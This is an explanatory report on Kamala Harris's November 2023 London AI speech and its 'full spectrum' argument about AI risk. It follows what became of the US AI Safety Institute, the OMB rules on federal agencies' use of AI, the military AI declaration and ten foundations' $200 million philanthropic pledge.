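# Kamala Harris's November 2023 London AI announcements and the $200 million philanthropic pledge

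## The London speech and how it was received

On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a sixteen-minute speech on artificial intelligence at the US Embassy in London. The AI Safety Summit, hosted by British prime minister Rishi Sunak, opened the same day at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles away. Harris argued that "AI safety" should cover harms such as wrongful imprisonment and faked photographs as well as the possible end of humanity.

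She also made four announcements, according to the White House summary in the American Presidency Project's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future*. The government was launching a US AI Safety Institute and publishing draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Thirty countries had joined a US-led declaration on military AI. Ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest.

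### The summit, the executive order and Harris's earlier role

Sunak called the summit so that governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups could discuss the risks of AI, which the UK government described as "especially at the frontier of development". Frontier AI meant mainly large general-purpose models, and the agenda covered biosecurity, cyberattacks and the loss of human control. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, was a concern throughout the event. A week earlier, ITPro Today reported, Sunak had warned of an extreme and unlikely case in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely". The program also included one roundtable on risks to society. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, which did not bind them to any specific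 action.

Two days before the speech, on 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* explained that a president cannot make new law this way and can only direct departments and agencies under existing statutes. The order's strictest provision used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era national security law, to require companies working on advanced models to notify the government and share their safety testing. Much of the rest called for studies, reports, and standards for watermarking AI-generated content. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Nover that the order did not ban some harmful uses of AI in federal law enforcement. Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center worried that it would subject modest-sized and open-source developers to scrutiny they had never expected.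 Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

Harris had worked on AI policy before the London speech. In May 2023 she brought the heads of Google, Microsoft and other companies to the White House, which Fortune (2024) described as a first step toward the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers later made. In July she met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders. Harris's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* lists ten guests, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice.

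Some members of Congress wanted Harris to raise the second group's concerns at the summit. On 31 October, Markey and Jacobs (2023) and 21 other members wrote asking her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" there. They called global security risks an important priority, but they wanted her to stress how automated decisions were already affecting people's access to housing, credit, jobs and education, and their treatment in criminal justice. The letter probably came too late to shape her speech, since the White House (2023) had been inviting reporters to it since 26 October, but it does show that her central claim already had supporters in Congress.

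### The argument of the speech

Harris spoke to about 250 guests, including former prime minister Theresa May. According to the White House transcript, she began by warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people call these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She called them profound "without question" and said they demanded global action.

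Harris then turned to threats that were "currently causing harm" and that, to many people, "also feel existential". She gave four examples and asked whether each was not existential for those affected. In the first, an older man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. In the second, an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, which are realistic images made with AI. In the third, a young father is wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. The fourth concerned the threat to democracy when people around the world cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-enabled falsehood. She concluded that anyone defining AI safety must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

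Before the speech, a White House official told reporters that Harris was arguing against the many people in the debate who wanted governments to give catastrophic threats "an overriding focus" (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). The official added that Harris liked to ask in reply, "existential to whom?", and believed that governments could and must deal with both kinds of harm.

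The conclusion is sound as far as it goes, and it doesn't depend on the word "existential". If a harm is serious, is happening now and is within a government's power to reduce, the government has a reason to act on it, whatever other risks it faces. The examples also exposed a gap in the Bletchley agenda. An insurer's algorithm or a police face-matching system need not be a frontier model, so a meeting about frontier models could easily omit both.

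Harris used "existential" in two senses. In the opening passage it describes a threat to the survival of the species, but in the first three examples it describes a disaster in one person's life. She marked the shift with the verb "feel", then dropped the verb when she came to her questions. The democracy example falls between the two, since disinformation could in principle end a democracy, though that is far from ending humanity. Using the same word for both kinds of harm suggests that they are equally serious, and nothing else in the speech supports that. Harris also offered no way to choose between them when setting priorities. Someone who thinks extinction outweighs almost everything could accept all four examples and still spend nearly the whole budget on bioweapons, while someone who thinks extinction far-fetched could applaud the opening and spend nearly all of it on the harms in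 the examples.

A day later, Harris added to the ambiguity by telling reporters at the summit that the definition of an existential threat "may differ depending on who is involved", according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023).

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk, and that the question was how to divide limited effort. He drew a comparison with cyber security. A decade or two ago, he wrote, governments feared a "Cyber 9/11" and focused on it, while criminals and hostile states used ordinary software flaws to steal data on an industrial scale. He thought Harris had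 handled the tension between remote and present dangers "a little more deftly" than Sunak because she made clear that Washington cared most about practical risks. His comparison holds only if an AI catastrophe is as remote as the cyber one turned out to be, which people worried about extinction dispute.

### Upstaging Sunak

Much of the British reaction concerned the timing. Some executives and lawmakers suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow the summit, according to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023). Two sources told the agency that Harris had invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that Wednesday, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. "It undermines the core focus here", said Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London AI firm Builder.ai. A source in Britain's technology department was more relaxed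 about the American "policy blitz", but said the department would rather guests stayed.

Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the timing was "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain led on AI safety. The previous week Sunak had promised the world's first AI safety institute. Now the Americans were announcing their own, and Harris was speaking away from the conference to get more press attention.

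Politico's Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt gave the fullest account of what the Americans intended. Their article, which the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project later reprinted as *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024), opened with the line that Harris had "just showed Rishi who's boss". They called her "full spectrum" passage a "gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on existential risk. Her aides told them that one aim was to present the American approach as a blueprint for every country, including the UK. Officials also said that she had pressed colleagues as early as June for a timetable to finish the executive order quickly. Her aides explained that she does not like to arrive on foreign trips empty-handed.

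The British government denied any grievance. *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum' of AI*, in The Independent, quotes a Downing Street source as saying the speech was "all part of it". Asked on a Politico podcast whether Washington had stolen his thunder, Sunak said he thought "actually the opposite", and when Harris came to Downing Street that evening he called her speech "incredibly significant". Hosts usually say such things to guests, so stronger evidence comes from a British official, who told Bloomberg that the Americans had informed London about their institute months before and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit.

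So the speech hardly took the British government by surprise. There was probably some rivalry, though, since the aides' own account makes it hard to deny that Harris's team wanted to lead. Martin, for the Blavatnik School of Government, offered a view more favourable to Britain, that a smaller power's summit had forced the United States to act. The dates give him a little support. Sunak sought Biden's backing for the summit on a visit to Washington in June, the same month in which officials say Harris pushed for a timetable, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

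Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, responded to the substance of the speech. He told reporters at Bletchley that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", according to a Politico report reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project. He said companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones, so the dangers of those models were near-term too. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the summit was about science fiction, but a weaker one to Harris, whose complaint was partly about which systems and which victims counted. Bioweapons and wrongful imprisonment can both be near-term risks and still compete for the same ministers' time.

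Harris attended two sessions at Bletchley on 2 November that were mostly closed to the press. According to the White House briefing in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023), she planned to press the "full spectrum" point with fellow leaders in the first session and to tell company heads in the second to put customers, communities and democracy ahead of profit. As she went in, she did not answer a reporter who called out to ask whether AI would "exterminate us".

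### Advocates and people worried about extinction

The warmest response came from groups already campaigning against the harms in her examples. On 10 November the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published a letter thanking Harris. Its nineteen signers included the project itself, the country's two big teachers' unions, digital rights groups such as Access Now and Fight for the Future, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Encode Justice, whose founder had been at the July meeting. They praised her for "shifting public attention" to discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes, facial recognition and disinformation. They added other cases, including deepfake videos in Slovakia's election and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition. They also welcomed the new institute and urged Congress to legislate.

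The signers took up only half of Harris's argument, leaving out bioweapons and threats to humanity as a whole. In announcing the letter, the Tech Oversight Project contrasted present harms with "industry-led talking points" that it said obscured them. Harris had not described the extreme threats that way.

Angus Colwell of the Spectator, a British magazine, heard the same half of the speech and was appalled. In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, published the next day, he complained that she had retreated to the language of civil rights when the technology "might kill all of us". He allowed that she had raised the possibility, though "not explicitly", which is ungenerous given that she had used the phrase "the very existence of humanity". He also objected that people already wrongly imprison one another and spread lies without AI. That is true, but an old injustice is just as worth preventing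 when a machine commits it, and a biased system can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases.

The speech drew new attention in July 2024, when Harris became the likely Democratic candidate for president. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* took the passage on bioweapons and cyberattacks as a sign that she took such risks seriously, and her call for legislation as good news for supporters of regulation. Others who feared human extinction from AI read the same passage as dismissing their concern.

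Both camps can find support in the transcript. Harris named the catastrophic threats once, near the start, and did not return to bioweapons or cyberattacks. She could hardly have left them out on the first day of a summit about them, so the mention is weak evidence that she took them seriously. But she also put "threats to humanity as a whole" first in her definition of AI safety, cited the new duty on developers to submit safety-test results, and announced an institute to set testing standards. The duty and the institute would matter for extreme risks as well as everyday ones. Her private views probably can't be recovered from sixteen minutes of prepared remarks, but the speech shows fairly clearly where she wanted the public's attention to go.

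Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House work on a blueprint for an AI "bill of rights", approved of this. She told Fortune that Harris had "opened the aperture of the conversation" about the risks of AI. Nelson was not a neutral judge. In July 2023 she and the philosopher Seth Lazar had published an essay, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", which the members of Congress cited when they asked Harris for a broader definition.

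## The three government measures and what became of them

Harris could announce the three government measures without a vote in Congress because each was a decision of the executive branch. Their different legal footing partly explains what happened to them after Trump took office in January 2025. Congress had already ordered the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write rules on federal agencies' use of AI, so the new administration could rewrite those rules but not simply drop them. No statute created the AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name twice and lost part of its mission. The Political Declaration on military AI was never legally binding.

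The White House fact sheet also listed three smaller items: a virtual hackathon to build AI that blocks robocalls made with synthetic voices, a call for international standards to authenticate official content and label AI-generated media, and a plan to work with the 38-country Freedom Online Coalition on a pledge about governments' own use of AI.

### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department put the new institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for measurement and technical standards. The White House assigned it to test models for dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. This assigned work covered both ends of the "full spectrum" in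 Harris's speech.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at Bletchley the same day. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, she spoke of "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI" and promised standards, testing environments, a consortium of outside partners and a formal partnership with Britain's institute. She did not mention discrimination. She may only have been tailoring her remarks to a summit on frontier models, but the press release from the Department of Commerce (2023) also emphasized "evaluating the most advanced AI models".

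The institute could not compel companies to do anything. Other agencies would decide whether to turn its guidance into rules, and it needed developers' consent to test their models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that under Biden leading companies volunteered to share details of their models and follow the government's testing guidelines. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

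Most of the institute's other early steps concerned staffing and alliances. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In 2024 Raimondo signed the partnership with Britain. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called it the "culmination" of her promise at Bletchley. When the next AI summit opened in Seoul that May, the Department of Commerce published a strategy for the institute and announced plans for a global network of similar institutes.

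The institute existed to carry out tasks set by Biden's executive order, but it stayed open after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The change was smaller than his remarks suggest, since Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would continue to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities while paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the center also became industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

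The range of harms changed more. The center's current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. Staff also assess foreign models for back doors and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology. The list still includes cyberattacks and bioweapons, but algorithmic discrimination, privacy and transparency have been removed, so it no longer covers the everyday harms that Harris stressed in London.

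ABC News put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By August members of Congress were asking why the capability reports had stopped.

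The Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is a little too sweeping. NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, about a week after Hsiao's article. On 24 November the center also released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user, for example in building a weapon.) The research that the center stopped publishing is probably on the leading American models, which most people would want to read about.

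Some of the most sensitive testing has meanwhile moved to a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, set up by an executive order of June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a secret threshold, and the government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they release the model to selected partners. The article objects that the same official sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check. The White House also did not publish the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

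On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Department of Commerce, 2026). Two weeks later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would leave the center for the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

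Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view is plausible, given that the center had a budget of $10 million and no permanent head. But if the reported dates are right, the public reports stopped after Lutnick brought in the White House officials. That timing makes the critics' worry harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that the officials ordered the halt.

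*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with its own testing regime and let the government block dangerous models, a power that neither the institute nor its successors ever had.

### Rules for federal agencies

OMB published its draft memo on agencies' use of AI on 1 November 2023 and took comments until 5 December, as it announced in *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023). The draft singled out uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, in fields such as health, federal benefits, policing and immigration. According to the White House fact sheet, agencies would have to assess the impact of these systems, monitor and reduce their risks, train their operators, notify and consult the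 public, and offer people a way to appeal.

The draft did not bind any agency. OMB received 208 submissions and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Several commenters feared that an agency could escape the rules by giving a policing or immigration system some trivial national security purpose. OMB replied that the executive order required it to leave out national security systems, and that federal law limits what counts as one. Commenters also thought that agencies' chief AI officers would have too much freedom to waive the rules. In response, OMB required the officers to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary with the reasons. But it refused to commit in advance to cutting the budgets of agencies that broke the rules.

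One commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to make an agency switch off a non-compliant system. OMB cited two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. The first directs OMB to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI, and both require periodic updates.

The final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), took effect on 28 March 2024. Every agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, and most had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make their systems comply, so the rules had been fully in force for less than two months when Trump returned to office.

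On 3 April 2025 Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its opening pages are full of impatience with "bureaucratic bottlenecks". The appendix is much closer to what it replaced. Vought merged the two old categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, into a single one called "high-impact", as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explained. An AI use is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. For these uses agencies must still do the following:

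- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harm
- train operators
- keep human oversight
- offer human review and appeals
- take feedback from users and the public

They had 365 days to document all this, and they must stop using a system that falls short.

IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* says the new rules "share the same DNA" as Biden's. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told IAPP that the likeness showed a growing consensus about good practice. The statutes also partly explain the likeness. Vought acknowledged in a footnote that the 2020 act required him to issue a memo. But the acts give OMB considerable discretion over the contents, so keeping the appeals and impact assessments was probably also a choice.

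Some safeguards did disappear. The new list has no equivalent of the Biden-era requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. Public consultation has shrunk to an option to submit feedback "where appropriate". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the list of presumed high-impact uses no longer included election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. Brookings also treated the public disclosure of waivers as new in 2025, but OMB had already required it in March 2024.

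In December 2025, OMB added further rules on buying large language models. Its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts require compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that break them. The principles call for historical accuracy and objectivity and forbid slanting answers toward "ideological dogmas", according to Government Executive (2025). The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It addresses political bias in chatbots, which Harris's announcement did not cover.

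To see what the rules do for an individual, suppose a federal agency buys software that scores people on disability benefits, and staff stop payments based mainly on the score. One man loses his payments because his score is wrong.

Under the November 2023 draft, the agency would have had to assess the software's impact, watch for errors and train the staff who read the scores. It would also have had to tell the public about the system and consult people on it. The man could have expected to hear that AI had counted against him, and he would have had a way to appeal.

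Under the current rules, OMB presumes that software is high-impact if it decides whether someone stays eligible for benefits. The agency must test it in advance. If the vendor won't share the code, staff must run cases through the software and study the results. The impact assessment must cover data quality, including what the data contains about legally protected groups, and any planned steps against unlawful discrimination. A reviewer inside the agency who did not work on the software must comment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The man is still due a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and the agency may use its ordinary appeals process.

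So he keeps most of the protection, but he may not find out that he needs it. Other laws may well require the agency to tell him that his payments are stopping, but the current memo doesn't require it to tell him that software was the reason, so he may not know there is a score to dispute.

The agency can also avoid the requirements in some cases. An official can document that the score is not a principal basis for the decision, perhaps because staff re-examine every file. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would raise the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, though the agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. If the agency ignores the memo, the man cannot rely on it in court, since it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and enforcement is up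 to the agency and OMB.

Both sets of rules cover only federal agencies' use of AI, so they address only a small part of the examples Harris used in her speech. OMB has no authority over a private insurer's algorithm, though it presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency uses it to allocate care under public insurance. It presumes the same of facial recognition by federal investigators, but the rules don't bind city police, and they don't cover an abusive partner's deepfakes. The draft was a serious attempt to regulate the government's own use of AI, and most of it has lasted, but it was narrower than the speech suggested.

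### The military declaration

The United States first issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. According to the White House fact sheet, governments that endorse it agree that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. They also agree that armed forces should train their personnel properly, build in critical safeguards, and subject AI capabilities to rigorous testing and legal review. The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, so it is not legally binding.

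Harris said in London that 30 countries had joined the United States, while the fact sheet on the archived White House website names 31, apparently because it includes Canada. An earlier version, which the American Presidency Project keeps as *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), gives the number as 30 and leaves Canada out. The archived version adds Canada and the words "As of November 1". Canada probably joined too late for the speech, and the White House then updated its page.

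Most of the 31 endorsers were European, including Britain, France and Germany. Japan, Australia, Singapore, Liberia, Malawi and Morocco had also joined, but China and Russia had not. China signed the Bletchley Declaration that same day, which suggests that it was more willing to sign a general statement about AI risk than an American text about weapons. The number of endorsers passed 50 during 2024.

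The Declaration had the weakest legal force of the three measures, and it covered military AI, which the other two reached least. OMB's rules, in both the 2024 version and the current one, exclude AI that forms part of a national security system. It is hard to tell from those rules what the Trump administration thinks of the Declaration. In its April 2025 memo, OMB referred agencies to the Defense Department's existing strategy on responsible AI and its directive on autonomy in weapons, so the administration had at that point kept some domestic policy on the same subjects. The memo does not list the Declaration with them, but this is only faint evidence of indifference, since OMB was citing internal American policies and had no particular reason to include an international one.

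## The ten foundations and what the $200 million counted

Harris's fourth announcement was a pledge by ten foundations to steer their AI grants toward five priorities she had set. The foundations valued their work at more than $200 million, but they had committed most of that sum, and possibly all of it, before she spoke. They do not appear to have published a breakdown by funder, period or grantee, so outsiders can't tell how much was new.

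### Who the ten were

Donors with technology fortunes tended to fund work on AI's potential benefits, while other foundations tended to fund work on its dangers, according to *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's July 2023 survey of the field. The money behind the ten foundations came from both technology fortunes and other fortunes.

The Ford Foundation, built on the Ford family's car money, had an endowment of $16 billion. In January 2021 its technology program had 118 grantees and an annual budget of $14 million, according to the foundation's *Technology and Society* (2021). That budget paid for work on broadband access and surveillance as well as AI. The MacArthur Foundation, built on an insurance fortune, has about $9 billion in assets, its president told Fast Company Middle East. Sears and Castleberry recall in *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered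 Future with AI* that MacArthur had been funding work on AI's social effects for several years and adopted its first strategy for the field in 2020.

The Open Society Foundations, created by the investor George Soros, are among the world's biggest private backers of human rights groups. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, one of the larger American family foundations, draws on the fortune of a Hewlett-Packard co-founder and is best known for its work on conservation and reproductive health. The much smaller Wallace Global Fund supports progressive activists with money that came from the seed-corn business of Henry Wallace, vice president under Franklin Roosevelt. Democracy Fund works on American elections and journalism with money from eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The pledge announcements don't link any particular AI project to Packard, Wallace or Democracy Fund.

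Omidyar also funded the Omidyar Network, so two of the ten foundations had the same benefactor. The network invests in companies and makes grants, and by 2023 it was funding both scientific uses of AI and campaigns on privacy and regulation. The Kapor Foundation, set up by the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and his wife, Freada Kapor Klein, focuses on racial equity in technology.

The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and made "trustworthy AI" its main focus in 2019. *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles* (Alotta, Byrd and colleagues, 2023) put the foundation's spending on AI philanthropy and advocacy at about $20 million a year. Mozilla's projects included Common Voice, an open collection of recorded speech in more than 100 languages, and research on the software that landlords use to screen tenants.

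The Heising-Simons Foundation was new to AI. Mark Heising, a technology investor, and Liz Simons, the daughter of hedge fund founder Jim Simons, started it in 2007. It had given away $1.13 billion by early 2024, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Leader of This Growing West Coast Funder*. Sushma Raman, who became its president in 2023, chose technology as the theme of a fund the foundation sets aside for its chief executive.

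Several of the ten already supported the same people. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 to study AI's harms to marginalized groups, with $3.7 million from five funders. Four of them later took part in the pledge: MacArthur, Ford, Open Society and the Kapor Center, Kapor's sister organization. Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla also backed the Algorithmic Justice League, whose founder, Joy Buolamwini, is known for her research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Some of the ten had therefore been funding work for years on biased facial recognition, one of the four examples Harris used.

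### The five priorities

The foundations adopted Harris's priorities in a joint statement, which the Ford Foundation and others published on 1 November. Under each one they described the kinds of project they were supporting:

- Democracy and rights: defending elections, countering disinformation, and developing rules for AI that respect rights and protect historically marginalized communities.
- Innovation in the public interest: helping policymakers understand and use AI, changing how universities teach computer science, and investing in inclusive technology.
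- Workers: giving workers a say in how employers use AI, protecting labor rights, and developing new economic thinking on competition, trade and industrial policy.
- Transparency and accountability: holding AI companies responsible for racial, social and economic bias, and studying monopoly and unequal power in the technology industry.
- International rules: drafting policy frameworks, researching discrimination, and getting civil society groups a seat where governments negotiate.

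The list covers most of what a progressive foundation might do about technology. A grant to a newsroom that investigates algorithms could fit the first or fourth priority, and a grant to a union could fit the third or fifth. The foundations could therefore sign up without changing much of their existing work, and they presented the projects as examples of "ongoing work" that built on "years of investment".

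### Whether the money was new

The announcements describe the $200 million differently. From the wording that points most clearly to the future to the one that points most clearly to the past, they run as follows:

- The Mozilla Foundation (2023) was joining a coalition "to invest $200 million".
- The foundations had "already made an initial commitment of $200 million", according to Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
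- They had "collectively committed more than $200 million", in the words of the White House fact sheet.
- They were "collectively contributing more than $200 million", in the joint statement.
- They were "already investing more than $200 million", according to the MacArthur Foundation.
- They "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", according to Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*.

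The press added to the confusion. Beasley (2023) began *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, an article for the development news site Devex, by reporting that the coalition "will invest at least $200 million". Further down, she wrote that the foundations said they had invested $200 million so far and had not yet said how much more they would invest.

Her second version is more believable. It fits what MacArthur and Open Society wrote about their own money, and they had no reason to understate the pledge. Harris herself used the word "already". She also said the foundations had acted "in response to my call", but in the transcript that phrase refers to their decision to join her, and the next sentence describes the $200 million as something they had done before. A listener could easily have combined the two statements and concluded that she had raised $200 million.

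The wordings also conflict less than they seem to, because foundations often approve a grant once and pay it over several years. In August 2023 Ford approved $1.33 million for the Algorithmic Justice League, and the Ford Foundation grant record lists the term as July 2023 to June 2026. When Harris spoke, 32 of the 36 months remained. Ford could truthfully have described that money as committed, invested or being contributed, and the grantee could still have expected to do most of the work later. But for judging the pledge, it was not new money, because Ford had approved it before the announcement. Nothing published shows whether Ford counted this grant toward the pledge.

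The evidence about timing is clearest for the Heising-Simons Foundation, whose grants came before the pledge. Inside Philanthropy reported that Raman had already picked her theme and the foundation had started making grants when the Biden administration invited it to join the coalition. The foundation's *CEO Fund* page has entries for three of the grantees dated July 2023, almost four months before the speech.

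The best candidate for new money is a $30 million commitment from the Omidyar Network on 5 December 2023. The Omidyar Network (2023) called it an "initial" investment in generative AI and part of the funders' initiative that the White House had launched. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described it as the "first out the door", which could mean that the $200 million had not yet been spent and included $30 million that Omidyar had set aside but not announced. If the total covered only past commitments, the $30 million came on top of it. Either way, its size suggests that the funders announced some new spending soon after the pledge.

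The foundations' promise to coordinate was the clearest new element. They said they would plan new actions together and meet in 2024 with people from other sectors to review progress. The White House said the foundations were forming a network for new giving.

### Aligned grantmaking, with no pooled fund

Under the pledge, each foundation continued to choose its own grantees and pay them from its own budget, an arrangement called aligned grantmaking. In a pooled fund, by contrast, several foundations contribute money and one body makes the grants. Neither the joint statement nor the fact sheet mentions a shared fund, a manager or an application process.

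Some readers could understandably have expected a pooled fund. A week after the speech, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the word "pool" in its headline and credited the ten with having "seeded the program". (The Chronicle disclosed that Ford, MacArthur and Open Society help to fund it.) The NonProfit Times' *10 Philanthropies Pledge $200M To AI Public Interest Initiative* was more careful, noting that details of how the funders would distribute the money were not available by its deadline. MacArthur later joined Humanity AI, a coalition that does have a pooled fund, unlike the 2023 pledge, which shows that foundations use pooled and separate funding for different purposes.

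The distinction matters most to a charity looking for money. It could not apply to the $200 million initiative itself and would have had to approach the ten foundations one by one. MacArthur made its technology grants by invitation only, according to the foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*.

Alignment was quicker and easier for the funders. No board had to give up control of its money, and a foundation interested in workers didn't have to agree with one interested in elections. They could still influence one another. A Ford spokesperson told Beasley that Ford mostly gives its AI grantees multiyear general support, which they can spend as they see fit, and wanted other funders to do the same. Ford also hoped to bring in more members, since this was "not a closed circle of 10 foundations". But alignment is harder to verify than a pooled fund, which has a balance and a list of grants,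 because a foundation can call its grantmaking aligned without changing it.

### What the funders' own figures show

Heising-Simons came closest to reporting what it spent. On the day of the speech, Cino and Perkins (2023) wrote in *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* that the foundation's technology fund had awarded over $3 million in 2023, about 1.5% of the $200 million. They named three grantees: the Center on Race & Digital Justice, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Inside Philanthropy reported that the Algorithmic Justice League's grant was $400,000. It also reported grants of $400,000 to The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, and $300,000 to WITNESS, which helps people document human rights abuses on video.

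By June 2024 the Heising-Simons Foundation had awarded $7.88 million since Raman's arrival in 2023, including $3.19 million in 2024. That leaves about $4.7 million for 2023, well above the "over $3 million" figure from 1 November. The foundation may have made more grants in the last weeks of 2023, or the later figures may include more kinds of work, since they cover technology and society in general. Even the full $7.88 million is only about 4% of the $200 million.

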